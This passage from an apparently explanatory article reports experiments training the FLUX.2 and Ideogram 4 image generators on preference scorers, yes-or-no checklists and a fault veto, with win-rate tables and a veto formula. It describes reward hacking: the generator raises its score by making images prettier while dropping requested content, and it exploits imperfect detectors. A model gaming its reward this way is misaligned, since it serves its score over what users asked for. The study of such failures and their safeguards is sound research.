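| Preference score only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference score and checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| The same, plus a penalty for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| Final version, with all safeguards | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

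The margins of error are about 2.5 points. They don't cover differences between training runs, because each version comes from a single run.

When trained on the preference score alone, FLUX.2 barely improved or got worse, even though the score kept rising. Gemini rated images from both versions as following the prompt less well than the original's, and this worsened as training continued. Images from the version trained with the Arena scorer still looked at least as good as the original's. Ban and colleagues' explanation is that a single score lets gains in one quality offset losses in another. If making an image prettier is easier than including every requested object, training will make images prettier without making them include every object.

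Combining several scores is not enough to prevent this. Ban and colleagues also tried a published recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with added rewards for object checks and text rendering in some stages. The resulting generator won only 29.0% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 39.6% of those judged by GPT-5.4.

### Checklists and vetoes

The successful versions combine the preference score with two sets of yes-or-no questions. One set checks that the image contains what the prompt requested. The other checks for unwanted additions, but applies only to prompts that call for a literal reading. These versions scale each of the three rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within the current batch, then add them.

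Ban and colleagues then examined 205 images on which the trained generator had lost to the original. They found two recurring faults: garbled text that nobody had asked for, and photographic realism in place of a requested drawing style. In one case, a prompt for an image in the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photograph. They added a detector for each fault, and a detected fault cancels a positive preference score:

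new preference score = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the rescaled preference score, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, an image has a preference score of 1.5, a checklist score of 0.2 and an additions score of −0.5, for a total of 1.2. If the detector finds garbled text in the image, the preference score becomes 0 and the total falls to −0.3. A negative preference score stays the same whether or not the detector finds a fault.

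The veto gives the generator no extra reward for avoiding a fault. When a reward for passing the detectors replaced the veto, the win rate according to Gemini fell from 63.5% to 52.6% with the Arena scorer and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore. The detectors are imperfect too, so rewarding the generator for passing them gives it another score to exploit.

The overall win rate rose only when the weights of the generator trained with the veto were averaged with those of the one trained without it; the veto alone did not raise it. These two generators lost to the original on mostly different prompts, and the averaged generator did better than either.

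### What arena voters preferred

FLUX.2's Arena score was 1133 before training and 1202 afterwards. Under Arena's formula, a 69-point lead means the trained version would win about 60% of votes against the original. With the published uncertainties, the lead is between roughly 50 and 88 points, or 57% to 62% of votes. If the version on Arena was the one trained with the Arena scorer, which seems likely, its estimated share of human votes is between GPT-5.4's 57.2% and Gemini's 66.0%.

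This trial is the best evidence that such training can improve a recent generator as judged by ordinary users. It isn't an outside test of the scorer, though, because the same site supplied the scorer's training votes, the generator's training prompts and the final votes. The trial also doesn't separate the scorer's effect from that of the checklists.

The results for a second generator, Ideogram 4, are weaker. Its Arena score rose from 1204 to about 1224, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes. In the judges' comparisons, training Ideogram on a preference score without the checklists made it much worse. Its win rate as judged by Gemini was 26.6% with the Arena scorer and 33.4% with PickScore, even though both versions were also rewarded for rendering text correctly.

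### More votes, better generators

Ban and colleagues repeated the training of FLUX.2 with earlier versions of their scorer, saved after it had learned from fewer votes. All runs used the checklist and the penalty for unwanted additions, and Gemini judged the results:

| Votes used to train the scorer | Win rate over the original FLUX.2 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
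| 5.6 million | 64.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 100,000 votes. The gain from 100,000 to 500,000 is too small to distinguish from chance, and the last step took about 11 times as many votes to add three points.

The first row probably understates what 10,000 votes can do. The scorer processed about 1,000 votes at a time, so the earliest version had received only about ten weight updates. A scorer that went through the same 10,000 votes repeatedly might do much better. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. Held-out accuracy for the four versions would have shown directly how accuracy relates to the quality of the trained generator.

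### Why PickScore still helped

Despite its low accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, PickScore helped train a version of FLUX.2 that both judges preferred to the original in about 62% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 rated this version well above the one trained with the much larger Arena scorer, while Gemini rated it slightly below. For Ideogram 4 with the checklists, GPT-5.4 preferred the version trained with the Arena scorer, by 62.3% to 52.5%. The trial does not establish which scorer is better for training.

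PickScore seems to have improved the results. Training on the checklist alone gave a win rate of 36.6%, as judged by Gemini, and produced images with washed-out detail and missing styles. Adding PickScore raised the win rate to 57.7%. Some of that gain could come from giving the checklist less weight, which could be tested by replacing PickScore with a random score. But a gain of 21 points is hard to explain if PickScore contributed nothing.

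PickScore's low accuracy on expert pairs matters less in training for two reasons. Each update averages over more than 1,000 images, so random errors largely cancel and a weak but correct tendency remains. During training, the generator also produces many easy comparisons, such as a clean face against a distorted one, which the suite's filter tended to discard. PickScore is probably more accurate on those.

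The result is also relevant to same-generator pairs, for which the suite doesn't report PickScore's accuracy separately. Training compares only images that FLUX.2 made for the same prompt. If PickScore could only recognise which generator made an image, its scores would have added no useful signal.

Training exploits systematic errors, which averaging doesn't remove. The checklists and the veto limit this by penalising missing objects, garbled text and the wrong style, regardless of the image's PickScore. Pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones, so it can't show which of two equally accurate scorers will need more of these safeguards.
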